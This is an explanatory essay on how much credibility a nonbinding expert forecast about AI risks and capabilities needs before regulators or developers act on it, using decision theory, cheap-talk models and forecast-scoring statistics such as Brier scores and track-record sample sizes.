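# How credible a nonbinding expert forecast must be before AI regulators or developers act on it

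## Nonbinding forecasts and what it means to act on one

A nonbinding forecast is an estimate of a future event or quantity, and no law, contract or internal rule requires its recipient to act on it. In artificial intelligence (AI), such forecasts concern what AI systems will be able to do, how soon, and how much harm they may cause. Their intended readers include regulators (the public bodies that write or enforce rules for AI) and developers (the companies that build the most capable systems).

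Forecasts matter in this field because evidence about harm tends to come late. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with over 100 expert contributors, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. They can use a forecast in the meantime, but they have to decide how far to trust it, often years before anyone can check it. It is unclear whether a forecaster's reputation, public recognition or past accuracy determines that decision, and how much of that quality a regulator or company needs to see before changing course.

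### Forecasts, test results, legal findings and recommendations

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, a research group that collects and scores predictions, contains a typical nonbinding forecast. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked a standing panel of AI experts how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62%. The median superforecaster (someone who has repeatedly ranked among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments) answered 70%, and the general public 35%. Nobody is obliged to act on these forecasts, so a ministry could start drafting a law in response or do nothing.

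A safety test result, by contrast, describes a system that already exists, under conditions the testers chose. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The test results did not include the probability of an attack. To estimate that, somebody would have to add assumptions about how many people will try and how well the safeguards will hold, and the result would be a forecast.

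A forecast and a measurement can concern the same quantity. METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, publishes "time horizons" for AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a system completes at a stated success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any system would reach by the end of 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, with the survey still running, METR added a measured value for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos, which anyone could then compare with the forecast.

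A legal finding is a conclusion by a court or regulator that the facts of a case meet a legal standard, and its consequences follow whether or not the losing party agrees. A government order is not a finding, but it is equally binding. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended access by any foreign national to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had to comply regardless of what it thought of the government's reasoning.

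That directive also shows how exact a forecast has to be. In the survey that had closed two days earlier, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the directive, though it looks like such a restriction, because the models were already public when the government acted.

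Wording can move the numbers a very long way. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe a 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and her co-authors asked AI researchers for dates. The median date for an even chance of machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For full automation of labour it was 2116. An official who has heard only that "experts expect human-level AI around mid-century" has not really heard the forecast. (The overview by Sarma and colleagues, published by the research organisation RAND, is itself unusual: language models wrote most of the text, and the researchers checked and revised it.)

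A policy recommendation calls for someone to act. The campaign group ControlAI asked British parliamentarians to support a statement calling for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", and more than 100 had done so by February 2026, according to its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026). Such a demand rests on a forecast of what will happen without regulation and a judgement about which outcomes are worth preventing and what to give up to prevent them. A reader can accept the forecast and still reject the demand. The *International AI Safety Report* deliberately uses forecasts without making specific policy recommendations.

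### Who publishes AI forecasts

Expert surveys collect probabilities or dates from AI researchers, either once or, as with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, in repeated waves. Members of superforecaster panels answer the same questions and have strong tournament records, but may know less about AI. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus combine predictions from many participants. Scenarios such as *AI 2027* describe a dated sequence of events. Groups such as METR and Epoch AI measure trends in quantities like task length or computing power, which they or their readers then extrapolate. Prominent scientists, such as the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, give personal estimates in interviews and essays.

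Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, have moved earlier across several of these groups. In 2020 the Metaculus median was about 2070; by early 2026 it was about 2033, though its criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI. Sarma and colleagues treat agreement between independent methods as a stronger signal than any single method. But the methods may not be that independent, because survey respondents, platform users and scenario writers can all look at the same METR chart and may all revise their forecasts when it jumps. An official who receives three similar forecasts may therefore be seeing the same evidence each time.

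### Four steps from notice to action

Uptake is a decision-maker's use of a forecast. It has four steps, in which the decision-maker notices the forecast, believes it at least in part, cites it, and acts on it. A decision-maker can complete the first three steps without doing anything differently.

Suppose a forecasting panel estimates a 40% chance that criminals will use an AI system to shut down a hospital network within three years. The head of a ministry's AI office reads the panel's report and notices the forecast. She raises her own estimate from 10% to 25%, so she partly believes it, and she cites it in a briefing for the minister. The ministry then sends hospitals the same voluntary guidance, with the same budget, that it had planned before the report came out, so nobody has acted on the forecast.

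Somebody has acted on a forecast only if they would have done something different without it. If the ministry had decided to double the budget a month before the report, the forecast would deserve no credit for the increase. This is hard to judge in real cases because nobody can observe what would have happened without the forecast.

The ministry may have believed the panel and still not acted. Perhaps it lacks the legal power to require more of hospitals, or the minister accepts the 25% and thinks the money would save more lives elsewhere. Sarma and colleagues argue that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast may reach different conclusions because they differ in their values, options, constraints and tolerance for risk. They add that a probability alone is little help in choosing a measure. An official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether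 a given policy would lower that chance to 5% or leave it at 20%.

The steps also don't always come in this order. A politician may cite a forecast she does not believe because it supports a bill she already wanted. A company may change its plans because of a forecast and never mention it in public. Counting citations can therefore overstate a forecast's influence or miss it. *Powerful Predictions*, an overview of organisations that forecast in the hope of influencing AI policy, points out that much policy work may rely on forecasts without showing it, so outsiders can't easily tell how widely they are used.

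### Credibility and authority

*Evaluating expert advice in forecasting* (Önkal, Gönül and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments that separate two reasons a reader might believe a forecast. Presumed credibility is trust given to a forecaster because of status, such as a title, prize, employer or institution. For example, most people assume that a financial adviser knows more about shares than a taxi driver does, without having seen either of them pick shares. Experienced credibility is trust based on having seen how accurate the forecaster's past forecasts were.

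ControlAI's campaign statement relies on presumed credibility. It opens by citing "Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists, and CEOs of leading AI companies", who have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It gives no probability and no record of earlier predictions. An official who had received a group's quarterly estimates for three years and checked each against what happened would be relying on experienced credibility. An intermediate case, which may be the usual one in government, is an official who reads on a group's website that it has an excellent record. She hasn't checked the record herself and is trusting whoever compiled it, so her trust still depends partly on status.

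Experience with a source can also mislead. A short run of accurate forecasts may come from luck, as Önkal and colleagues caution, and lead the recipient to overrate the source.

The experts with the most status may have the least reason to build a forecasting record. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) describes a conference panel at which Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the superforecasters, argued that high-status forecasters gain little from giving explicit numbers. At best they tie, and if they are wrong they lose standing. Experts therefore use phrases like "a distinct possibility", which Tetlock said can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. Nobody can score such a phrase afterwards, so it adds nothing to a track record.

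Authority differs from both kinds of credibility because it obliges the recipient to comply. The US government had authority on 12 June, so it did not need Anthropic to find it credible. A forecaster without authority can influence the recipient only through persuasion.

A forecast can be binding for one recipient and nonbinding for another. Many AI developers have adopted safety frameworks, documents that set out how they will manage risks as their models improve, and some of these tie stronger protections to specific dangerous capabilities. If a framework required a company to delay a release whenever an outside panel put the risk of serious misuse above 10%, the panel's estimate would be binding for that company, though a regulator reading the same report could still ignore it. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and describe most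 risk management initiatives as voluntary.

### Measuring accuracy and influence

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should occur. Judging calibration takes more than one forecast. If a single event given a 70% chance does not happen, the forecaster may have misjudged the probability, or the event may be among the 30% that the forecaster expected not to happen.

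The Brier score puts a number on accuracy. It is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, with an event that happens coded as 1 and one that does not coded as 0:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, zero is perfect, and a person who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

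Tetlock named calibration and resolution as the two properties of good forecasting. Resolution is the ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that will not. Suppose seven of ten events happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, where lower is better. That is hardly better than the score from always saying 50%. Another forecaster, who gives 90% to the seven that happen and 10% to the three that do not, scores 0.01. An official choosing where to spend money needs resolution at least as much as calibration.

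Long-range AI forecasts are easy to score, but the outcome may not be known for decades. The experts' 62% forecast of a major harm event will score about 0.14 if the event happens and 0.38 if it does not, and the 0.38 cannot be confirmed until the end of 2050.

Influence has its own measure. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from one's own estimate to the adviser's that one moves:

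weight of advice = |final estimate − initial estimate| ÷ |adviser's estimate − initial estimate|

The official in the hospital example began at 10%, read a forecast of 40% and ended at 25%, so her weight of advice is 15 ÷ 30 = 0.5. A score of 0 means that she ignored the panel, and 1 means that she adopted its number. The score rises above 1 if she overshoots the forecast, and it is undefined if her initial estimate matched it. Because the formula drops plus and minus signs, it doesn't show whether she moved toward the forecast or away from it. If she distrusted the panel so much that she went down from 10% to 4%, she would score 0.2, the same as if she had gone up to 16%. Some researchers therefore also report "advice shift", which is the same fraction with the signs left in.

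Either way the measure stops at belief. The official's 0.5 is a large movement by any standard, and her ministry's plan stayed the same.

### Why the evidence is indirect

To test directly what makes regulators or developers act on an AI forecast, researchers could send them the same forecast, attribute it at random to sources that differ in status or past accuracy, and record what they decide. No study found so far has randomly varied the credibility of an AI forecast and observed such a decision.

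The closest study is probably Schiff and Schiff's *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023). They emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy, randomly varying whether the message contained a story, expert information or background on the organisation that sent it, and recorded clicks on links and attendance at a webinar. Those outcomes measure notice, the first step of uptake, and the experiment did not vary the standing of a forecaster.

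Another experiment used actual forecasts, but tested them on the public. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to a control group or one of three groups that read a prediction of job losses from "transformative AI", dated 2026, 2030 or 2060. Taken together, the predictions made people more concerned about technological unemployment but did not change their views on universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. This is consistent with people believing a forecast without acting on it, although these respondents had no decision to make, and Menon and Zhang varied the forecast's date but not its source.

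The direct test would be hard to run. Few companies build frontier models and few agencies regulate them, so the sample would be tiny. Their important decisions are rare and mostly confidential. An experimenter who invented credentials for a forecast would also deceive officials about a public danger.

The remaining evidence is indirect, and each kind addresses a different part of the problem. Decision theory gives the probability of harm that would justify a precaution, but it doesn't show whether officials reason that way. Scored track records identify accurate forecasters, whether or not anyone listened to them. Laboratory experiments can randomise a source's status and accuracy, and they measure belief well, but a student revising a share price forecast risks very little by being wrong. Experiments with officials and politicians involve people who hold real power, though the outcome measured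 may be as minor as a click. The records of public advisory bodies show whether governments responded to advice they were free to refuse. However, the advisers' reputations were not randomly assigned, so governments may have followed a respected body simply because its advice was easier to accept. Testimony and case reports come closest to actual decisions about AI, but they depend on participants who may misremember why they acted or have an interest in how the story is told.

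## Theory: how much weight a forecast needs to change a decision

The official in the hospital example raised her estimate from 10% to 25%, and her ministry kept its old plan. Whether that was a mistake depends on the action threshold, the probability of harm above which a protective measure's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A forecast that leaves her estimate below the threshold gives her no reason to act, however much she trusts it, but even one she trusts very little gives her a reason if it raises her estimate above the threshold.

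### The cost-loss rule

Suppose an agency is considering a measure that costs C and would prevent a share e of the loss L from a possible harm. Let p be the agency's probability that the harm will happen if it does nothing.

Without the measure, the agency's expected loss is pL. With the measure, it pays C for certain and still expects to lose p(1 − e)L, the part that the measure does not prevent. Acting is cheaper on average when

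C + p(1 − e)L < pL

Subtracting p(1 − e)L from both sides leaves C < peL, and dividing by eL gives the cost-loss rule:

act when p > C ÷ (eL)

In a hypothetical case, an agency puts the chance of a serious AI-enabled attack at 1%, and an outside panel puts it at 10%. The attack would cost $10 billion, and a $200 million measure would prevent it entirely, so e is 1. The threshold is $200 million ÷ $10 billion, or 2%. The measure is not worth buying at the agency's estimate, because it would save only $100 million on average, but it is worth buying at the panel's, where it would save $1 billion.

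The agency doesn't have to believe the panel's 10%. It only has to get from 1% to 2%, and the weight of advice that takes it there is

required weight = (threshold − own estimate) ÷ (forecast − own estimate)

which is (2 − 1) ÷ (10 − 1), or 0.11. The agency can dismiss almost nine-tenths of the gap between itself and the panel and still have reason to act. If the measure would prevent only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 4% and the required weight triples to 0.33.

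A forecast can change the decision only if the threshold lies between the agency's estimate and the panel's. If the attack would cost $100 billion, the threshold is 0.2%, and the agency should act on its own 1% estimate without waiting for the panel. If it would cost $1 billion, the threshold is 20%, and the agency should not act even if it adopts the panel's estimate. For a measure at this price, the panel's credibility matters only for losses between $2 billion and $20 billion.

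The rule assumes that the agency cares only about average cost. An agency that would accept a higher average cost to rule out the worst case has a lower threshold.

### Who bears the loss

Now suppose the company that developed the AI system makes the decision. It would pay the whole $200 million but bear only a fifth of the loss, or $2 billion, with the rest falling on victims, insurers and the state. Its threshold is therefore 10%. If it also starts from 1%, it needs a weight of 1, which means adopting the panel's forecast outright, and even then it only breaks even. If the measure prevents half the loss, the company's threshold rises to 20%, and no weight on the panel's forecast would be enough.

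So the agency needs to give the forecast a weight of only 0.11 to act on it, while the company needs to give it a weight of 1. A law that made the company liable for half the loss instead of a fifth would cut its threshold to 4% and its required weight to 0.33. The panel could spend years building a track record without reducing the required weight that much.

The cost can also fall on someone other than the decision-maker. An agency that orders companies to pay for a measure may treat it as nearly free and so set its threshold for acting too low. A minister who takes the blame for an unpopular rule this year, and expects to leave office before any attack, will set the threshold too high.

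### Averaging probabilities or odds

The required weight of 0.11 assumes that the agency averages probabilities. It could average log-odds instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 1% is odds of 1 to 99, 2% is 1 to 49, and 10% is 1 to 9. Log-odds are the logarithms of these ratios: −4.595, −3.892 and −2.197. The required weight is now

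(−3.892 + 4.595) ÷ (−2.197 + 4.595) = 0.703 ÷ 2.398 = 0.29

The required weight is higher on the logarithmic scale because that scale measures distance in multiples. Going from 1% to 2% covers one of the nine percentage points that separate the agency from the panel, but it also doubles the odds. Going from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds by 11, which is about three and a half doublings, so the required weight is one divided by three and a half, or 0.29.

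| Decision-maker and measure | Threshold | Weight needed, averaging probabilities | Weight needed, averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, measure prevents all the loss | 2% | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Agency, measure prevents half the loss | 4% | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Developer bearing a fifth of the loss | 10% | 1 | 1 |

The agency has to reach 2% under either method, but the weight it must give the panel to get there depends on the method. An agency that usually gives outside panels a weight of 0.2 will reach 2.8% if it averages probabilities, and should act, but it will reach only 1.6% if it averages log-odds, and should not act.

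Neither method is right in every case. Averaging probabilities is correct if the agency thinks that either the panel's analysis is sound or its own is, and the weight is its probability that the panel has it right. Averaging log-odds makes more sense if the agency treats the forecast as evidence, part of which it may already have taken into account. An official who "gives some weight" to a forecast has probably not chosen between them, and for rare disasters the choice can settle the decision. (Laboratory studies of advice usually calculate weights from the raw estimates, so their results correspond to the 0.11 and not to the 0.29.)

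### Measures that the agency can undo

The required weight also depends on whether the agency can change its decision later. Suppose a review in three months will show whether the panel's 10% or the agency's 1% is correct. Let w be the agency's probability that the panel is correct.

First, suppose that the agency must start now for the measure to be ready on time, but can cancel after the review. It spends $50 million before the review and the other $150 million only if it continues. If the review shows that the panel was right, continuing is worth $1 billion − $150 million = $850 million. If it shows that the agency was right, continuing would save only $100 million, less than the $150 million still to be spent, so the agency cancels. Starting is therefore worthwhile when 850w > 50, or when w is above 0.06. That is about half the 0.11 the agency needs if it must commit all the money at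 once.

Alternatively, suppose the agency can't recover any of the $200 million but can wait for the review, and starting late makes the measure a tenth less effective. In millions of dollars, acting now is worth 1,000w + 100(1 − w) − 200, or 900w − 100. If the agency waits, it buys the measure only if the panel is right, and then gains 900 − 200 = 700, so waiting is worth 700w. Acting now is better only when w is above 0.5.

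The same forecast therefore needs a weight of 0.06 if the agency can cancel its action, 0.11 if it must make a final decision now, and 0.5 if it can wait. An agency that finds a forecast only slightly credible may do well to look for a first step that takes few resources and can be reversed.

Few reviews will settle an AI forecast so clearly. Sarma and colleagues warn that if very capable systems arrive in the late 2020s, the most consequential decisions may come before the evidence that would resolve experts' disagreements. They favour investments that are useful on any timeline, such as the technical expertise to evaluate AI systems. Under the cost-loss rule, part of C is then spent on something the agency would want anyway, which lowers the threshold for acting.

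### If nobody agrees on the costs

One objection is that nobody knows C or L. If estimates of the cost run from $50 million to $1 billion, and estimates of the loss from $2 billion to $50 billion, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. A minister could then accept the panel's 10% forecast and still cite estimates that support either decision.

The downsides of regulation are particularly hard to estimate. Sarma and colleagues list compliance costs that favour large companies over startups, limits on defensive uses of AI, and research that the rules deter, which nobody can count. These downsides are spread widely and often appear late, so officials may give them too little weight compared with a vivid disaster.

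I think—

a minister might say—that the measure will cost $1 billion, not $200 million. That minister has no quarrel with the panel, and a better track record would not change his mind. The rule can't settle the dispute over costs, but it does show when the forecaster's credibility is beside the point.

Very large losses cause a different problem, because even a forecast given almost no weight can then justify action. If someone puts the loss at $10 trillion, the threshold for the $200 million measure is 0.002%. An agency that had thought the harm impossible would then have to act if it gave the panel's 10% forecast a weight of one part in 5,000. Sarma and colleagues make the same complaint about arguments from catastrophic risk, which can justify almost any precautionary spending when taken to extremes.

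Even a sensible threshold produces many false alarms. An agency that acts on forecasts of exactly 2% should expect that in 49 cases out of 50 the harm would not have happened even without the measure. Fifty measures cost it $10 billion, and it avoids one $10 billion loss. But if the agency is known to act on any forecast above 2%, campaigners who want the measure have a reason to publish a higher number whatever they believe. The agency therefore has to consider who is making the forecast and what they want. If the harm is real in only one case out of 200, it spends $40 billion to avoid the same loss.

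### Why regulators discount interested forecasters

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and could make it whether or not it is true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender whose message influences a receiver's action, which affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

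Wolitzky (2024) works through a simple version that fits AI regulation quite well in *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT. Suppose the severity of a danger is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely at the outset. A regulator wants a rule exactly as strict as the danger is severe. A safety advocate knows the severity and wants the rule to be 0.1 stricter.

If the regulator believed every number, an advocate who knew the severity was 0.5 would report 0.6. The regulator could subtract 0.1, but an advocate who expected this would report 0.7. Because the advocate can offset any expected correction in this way, the regulator can't learn the exact severity from the report.

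A vaguer message can be credible. Suppose the advocate says either "mild" or "serious", and the line between them is at 0.3. A regulator who hears "mild" knows that the severity is between 0 and 0.3 and sets the rule at the midpoint, 0.15. "Serious" means 0.3 to 1, so the rule is 0.65. An advocate who sees a severity of exactly 0.3 wants a rule of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so she gains nothing by moving the line. In general, the line falls at ½ − 2b, where b is the gap between the rules the two sides want (0.1 here). A gap of 0.05 allows up to three distinct messages, and at 0.25 or more the regulator learns nothing.

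If the forecast comes instead from a company leader who wants the rule to be 0.1 laxer, the line between "mild" and "serious" moves to 0.7. "Mild" now leads to a rule of 0.35, and "serious" to one of 0.85. The regulator would have chosen 0.5 without a forecast, so hearing "serious" moves the rule by 0.15 if it comes from the advocate and by 0.35 if it comes from the company leader. Hearing "mild" moves the rule more if it comes from the advocate.

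Regulators may not know what a company leader wants. A warning about powerful AI can also help attract investors, and strict rules may hurt smaller rivals more. Sarma and colleagues note that researchers at leading AI companies have an incentive to emphasise how much AI contributes to their own work. Duke University (2025) illustrates cheap talk with a manager who wants more investment than the shareholders do because he is building an empire. A leader like that may exaggerate what AI will be able to do and play down the danger, so a regulator might reasonably discount the leader's forecasts of AI capabilities but not their warnings of danger.

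Investors who own AI shares gain if other people expect rapid progress and light regulation, so their public forecasts should be discounted in a similar way. Their purchases are better evidence, because investors lose money if they are wrong. Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as a fairly robust sign that the industry expects progress, but warn that markets can form bubbles. Investors are also betting on profits, and a dangerous technology can be profitable, so their purchases don't show that AI is safe.

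An advocate who would support a stricter rule at any level of danger can't credibly report that level, but she may still be able to make credible comparisons. In an example Wolitzky takes from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and a buyer wants at most one. The seller only wants a sale, so the buyer learns nothing if she praises both, but she can credibly say which is better. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains as well. Similarly, an official might learn more from asking an advocate whether biological or cyber misuse is the greater risk than from asking how great either one is. This works only if the advocate doesn't care which risk gets the attention, and Wolitzky doubts that such results hold if the sender even slightly prefers one option.

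Regulators can also ask for evidence they can check. Wolitzky distinguishes cheap talk from verifiable information, which a sender can withhold but not invent. A company's forecast that its next model will be safe is cheap talk. If outsiders can repeat a test, they can verify its result, but they still have to judge what it implies about the future.

Real people don't behave exactly as the models assume. In an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh, decision-makers partly discounted biased recommendations, and most experts were somewhat reluctant to lie. Disclosing the experts' incentives could improve communication but did not guarantee unbiased advice. Declaring funding at the front of an AI forecast is therefore useful, but readers still need to discount the forecast for possible bias.

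### Credibility that a forecaster can spend

A regulator who deals with the same forecaster for years can learn something about her motives. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. People become credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, but in some situations they benefit from exploiting that reputation.

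A group that publishes accurate forecasts of benchmark scores for three years may be honest, or it may be building trust so that it can mislead parliament in the week of a vote on an AI bill. Its forecasts would look the same in either case, because a dishonest group also has good reason to be accurate while little is at stake. The record is therefore good evidence of the group's skill, but weaker evidence that it will be honest in the forecast that matters most to it.

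A forecaster who expects to need her credibility later will resist exploiting it for short-term gain. Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), in *Fool Me Once*, found this restraint in an experiment on joint ventures. Leaders knew more about the returns than their followers did, and often gained more from investment. To protect their credibility, they sometimes refrained from advising followers to invest, even when that advice might have profited them. An AI company that expects to face the same regulator for a decade has a similar reason for restraint.

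Concern for credibility restrains people less when they think they will soon have little use for it. Examples are an advocate who believes the next vote is the last chance to prevent a catastrophe and a founder who is about to sell his shares.

### Forecasters who want to look accurate

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, showed that experts with no stake in a decision often still have a reason not to report what they know. The expert in their model wants only to seem well informed. An evaluator hears her message, sees what happens, and revises his opinion of her ability.

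In the simplest version an event either happens or doesn't, and the expert gets a private signal pointing one way or the other. Her ability t runs from 0 to 1, and her signal is right with probability (1 + t)/2. Neither she nor the evaluator knows t, but both know its expected value, E. She reports truthfully only if the event's prior probability q satisfies

(1 − E)/2 ≤ q ≤ (1 + E)/2

For a disaster with a prior probability of 1%, E must be at least 0.98, meaning the expert's signals are right at least 99% of the time.

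Suppose they are right 90% of the time, and her signal points to disaster. By Bayes' rule, the probability of disaster rises from 1% to 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.099), or 8.3%. That is four times the invented agency's threshold, so the agency should buy the measure. But 11 times out of 12 no disaster will follow and she will look like a poor forecaster, so she protects her reputation by keeping quiet. Giving the exact figure of 8.3% doesn't help, because it still reveals that her signal pointed to disaster, and the evaluator will probably conclude the signal was bad.

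In their main examples, Ottaviani and Sørensen find that experts lean towards what everyone already expects because they fear that an extreme forecast will look like noise. Their companion article, *Professional advice* (2006), reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that an expert can at best convey the direction of her information but not its strength, and can convey nothing if opinion is already concentrated enough.

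Competition for prizes, by contrast, pushes forecasts away from the consensus. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, compare an expert who wants a good reputation with one who wants to win a contest. Suppose that the usual forecast for some AI milestone is 2040, an expert's own evidence points to 2030, and the two deserve equal weight. Her honest forecast is 2035. If her audience assumes she is honest, she can improve her reputation by forecasting about mid-2037 instead. In a contest with a single prize, she does better by forecasting a date earlier than 2035, because fewer rivals will share the prize if she is right. A sophisticated audience can correct for some of this if it knows whether she is seeking a good reputation or a prize.

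These distortions may be worse in practice than in theory. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2023), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, ran the reputational game in a laboratory and found widespread misreporting even where truth-telling could have been an equilibrium.

Tetlock described the same incentive at the Harvard Kennedy School panel in June 2026, when he said that high-status forecasters gain little by giving numbers. A small calculation shows when he is right. Suppose an audience gives a famous scientist a 90% chance of being a good forecaster, and that good forecasters call 80% of questions correctly and others 50%. One correct call raises the 90% to 94%, and one wrong call lowers it to 78%. Because she is more likely to be right than wrong, the small gains offset the larger losses and her reputation stays at 90% on average. If she cared only about that average, she would lose nothing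 by giving numbers.

Tetlock's claim therefore needs a further assumption, such as that a famous forecaster already gets all the invitations she can and wouldn't benefit from the extra four points. That is plausible for a Nobel laureate. An unknown forecaster who starts at 10% rises to 15% if she is right and falls to 4% if she is wrong, but she may not mind the fall because nobody was listening to her before. Officials may therefore get most of their numerical forecasts from unknown forecasters.

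Scoring can remove some of the incentive to keep quiet. The expert with the 8.3% estimate expects a Brier score of 0.076 if she reports it honestly and a slightly worse 0.083 if she reports zero, so honesty is the better choice if she cares only about her average score. The gap is so small that it would show up in her record only after many forecasts.

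## Scored records: what a track record proves about an AI forecaster

How many forecasts it takes to reveal a difference in skill depends on how large the difference is and how much luck each question involves. Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, and the better one's Brier score is lower by 0.02 on average. On a single question the gap may be much wider, or may favour the worse forecaster. Assume that these gaps have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they scatter around their average) of 0.15. The number of questions needed is then

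n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 ÷ 0.02)² ≈ 440

The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the difference is 0.05, about 70 questions are enough.

Real differences between forecasters' scores tend to be small. ForecastBench is a public benchmark that compares the forecasts of AI systems with those of people. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) gives Brier scores on the benchmark's market questions of about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI system, a gap of 0.02. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one such system, gives 0.111 for the superforecasters' median answer and 0.145 for the general public's. Even that larger gap of 0.034 would take about 150 questions to establish, under the same assumption about scatter.

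Rankings based on fewer questions can reverse quickly. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecaster median on ForecastBench's preliminary table. By April, after more questions had resolved, only one still did. (The source is again Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the result.)

It takes so many questions because a well-informed forecaster often loses to a worse one by bad luck. Suppose an event has a true probability of 80%, and one forecaster knows this and answers 80% while another answers 70%. The first forecaster's score is better by 0.05 if the event happens (0.04 against 0.09) and worse by 0.15 if it doesn't (0.64 against 0.49). Her advantage averages only 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.08, so the formula gives about 500 questions.

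Few AI forecasters have answered 440 questions, and their questions are often not independent. A single new model can settle questions about mathematics, coding and hacking in the same week. If questions come in groups of ten, and the score gaps within each group have a correlation of 0.3, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, from 440 to about 1,600.

Large contests also produce lucky winners. If 421 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, there is about a one-in-three chance that somebody gets all ten right, and four or five of them will probably get at least nine.

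But an official who has to rely on one of two forecasters doesn't need proof at the 5% level. If the true gap between them is 0.02, the better forecaster will be ahead after 38 questions about four times in five. That lead is too weak to prove skill by a journal's standards, but it is a good reason to choose whoever is ahead if both forecasters cost the same to consult.

### Ten years without a disaster

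Track records are much less useful for rare events. Suppose one group puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 5%, and ten years pass without one. The first group's forecast gave this outcome a probability of about 90% (0.99¹⁰), and the second group's gave it about 60% (0.95¹⁰). The evidence favours the first group by only about 1.5 to 1.

An official who trusted the two groups equally at the start should now give the first a weight of 60% and the second 40%. This lowers her own estimate of the annual risk from 3% to 2.6%. If her threshold for acting is 2%, ten years of outcomes have not changed what she should do. It would take 73 quiet years for the evidence to favour the first group by 20 to 1.

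The groups could also forecast smaller incidents, which happen more often and would produce a record sooner. The official would then have to assume that skill at predicting small incidents carries over to large ones.

### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

An official who follows only one panel can't compare scores, but she can check whether the panel is calibrated. However, a forecaster can pass that check without knowing anything about AI. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who chooses her numbers partly at random can be nearly calibrated in the long run, whatever happens.

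In one version of the method, the forecaster gives only multiples of 10% and tracks her record. For example, events she put at 30% may have happened 36% of the time, so 30% has been too low, while events she put at 40% may have happened 34% of the time, so 40% has been too high. For the next event, she picks 30% or 40% at random. If the event happens, the error at 30% grows if she picked 30%, and the error at 40% shrinks if she picked 40%. If it doesn't happen, the effects are reversed. She sets the odds of picking each number so that the expected changes cancel.

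If one of her numbers is already accurate enough, she uses it. Otherwise, she can always find such a pair of neighbouring numbers, because a forecast of 0% can't be too high and a forecast of 100% can't be too low, so the errors must switch direction somewhere between them. The method works even against an opponent who knows it and chooses the outcomes, provided the opponent can't see each random pick in advance.

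Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that the problem extends well beyond calibration. If a test depends only on forecasts and outcomes, ends after a fixed number of them, and would pass someone who knew the true probabilities at least 95% of the time, an ignorant forecaster can also pass it at least 95% of the time by randomising. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature, which chooses the random process that produces the outcomes. If the forecaster knew that process, she could report its probabilities and pass at least 95% of the time. The minimax theorem, which applies to games where one side's gain is the other's loss, then guarantees that she has a single randomised strategy that works against every process.

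The official can't fix the test by also requiring resolution. If the events were coin tosses, a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would have no resolution either, and would fail.

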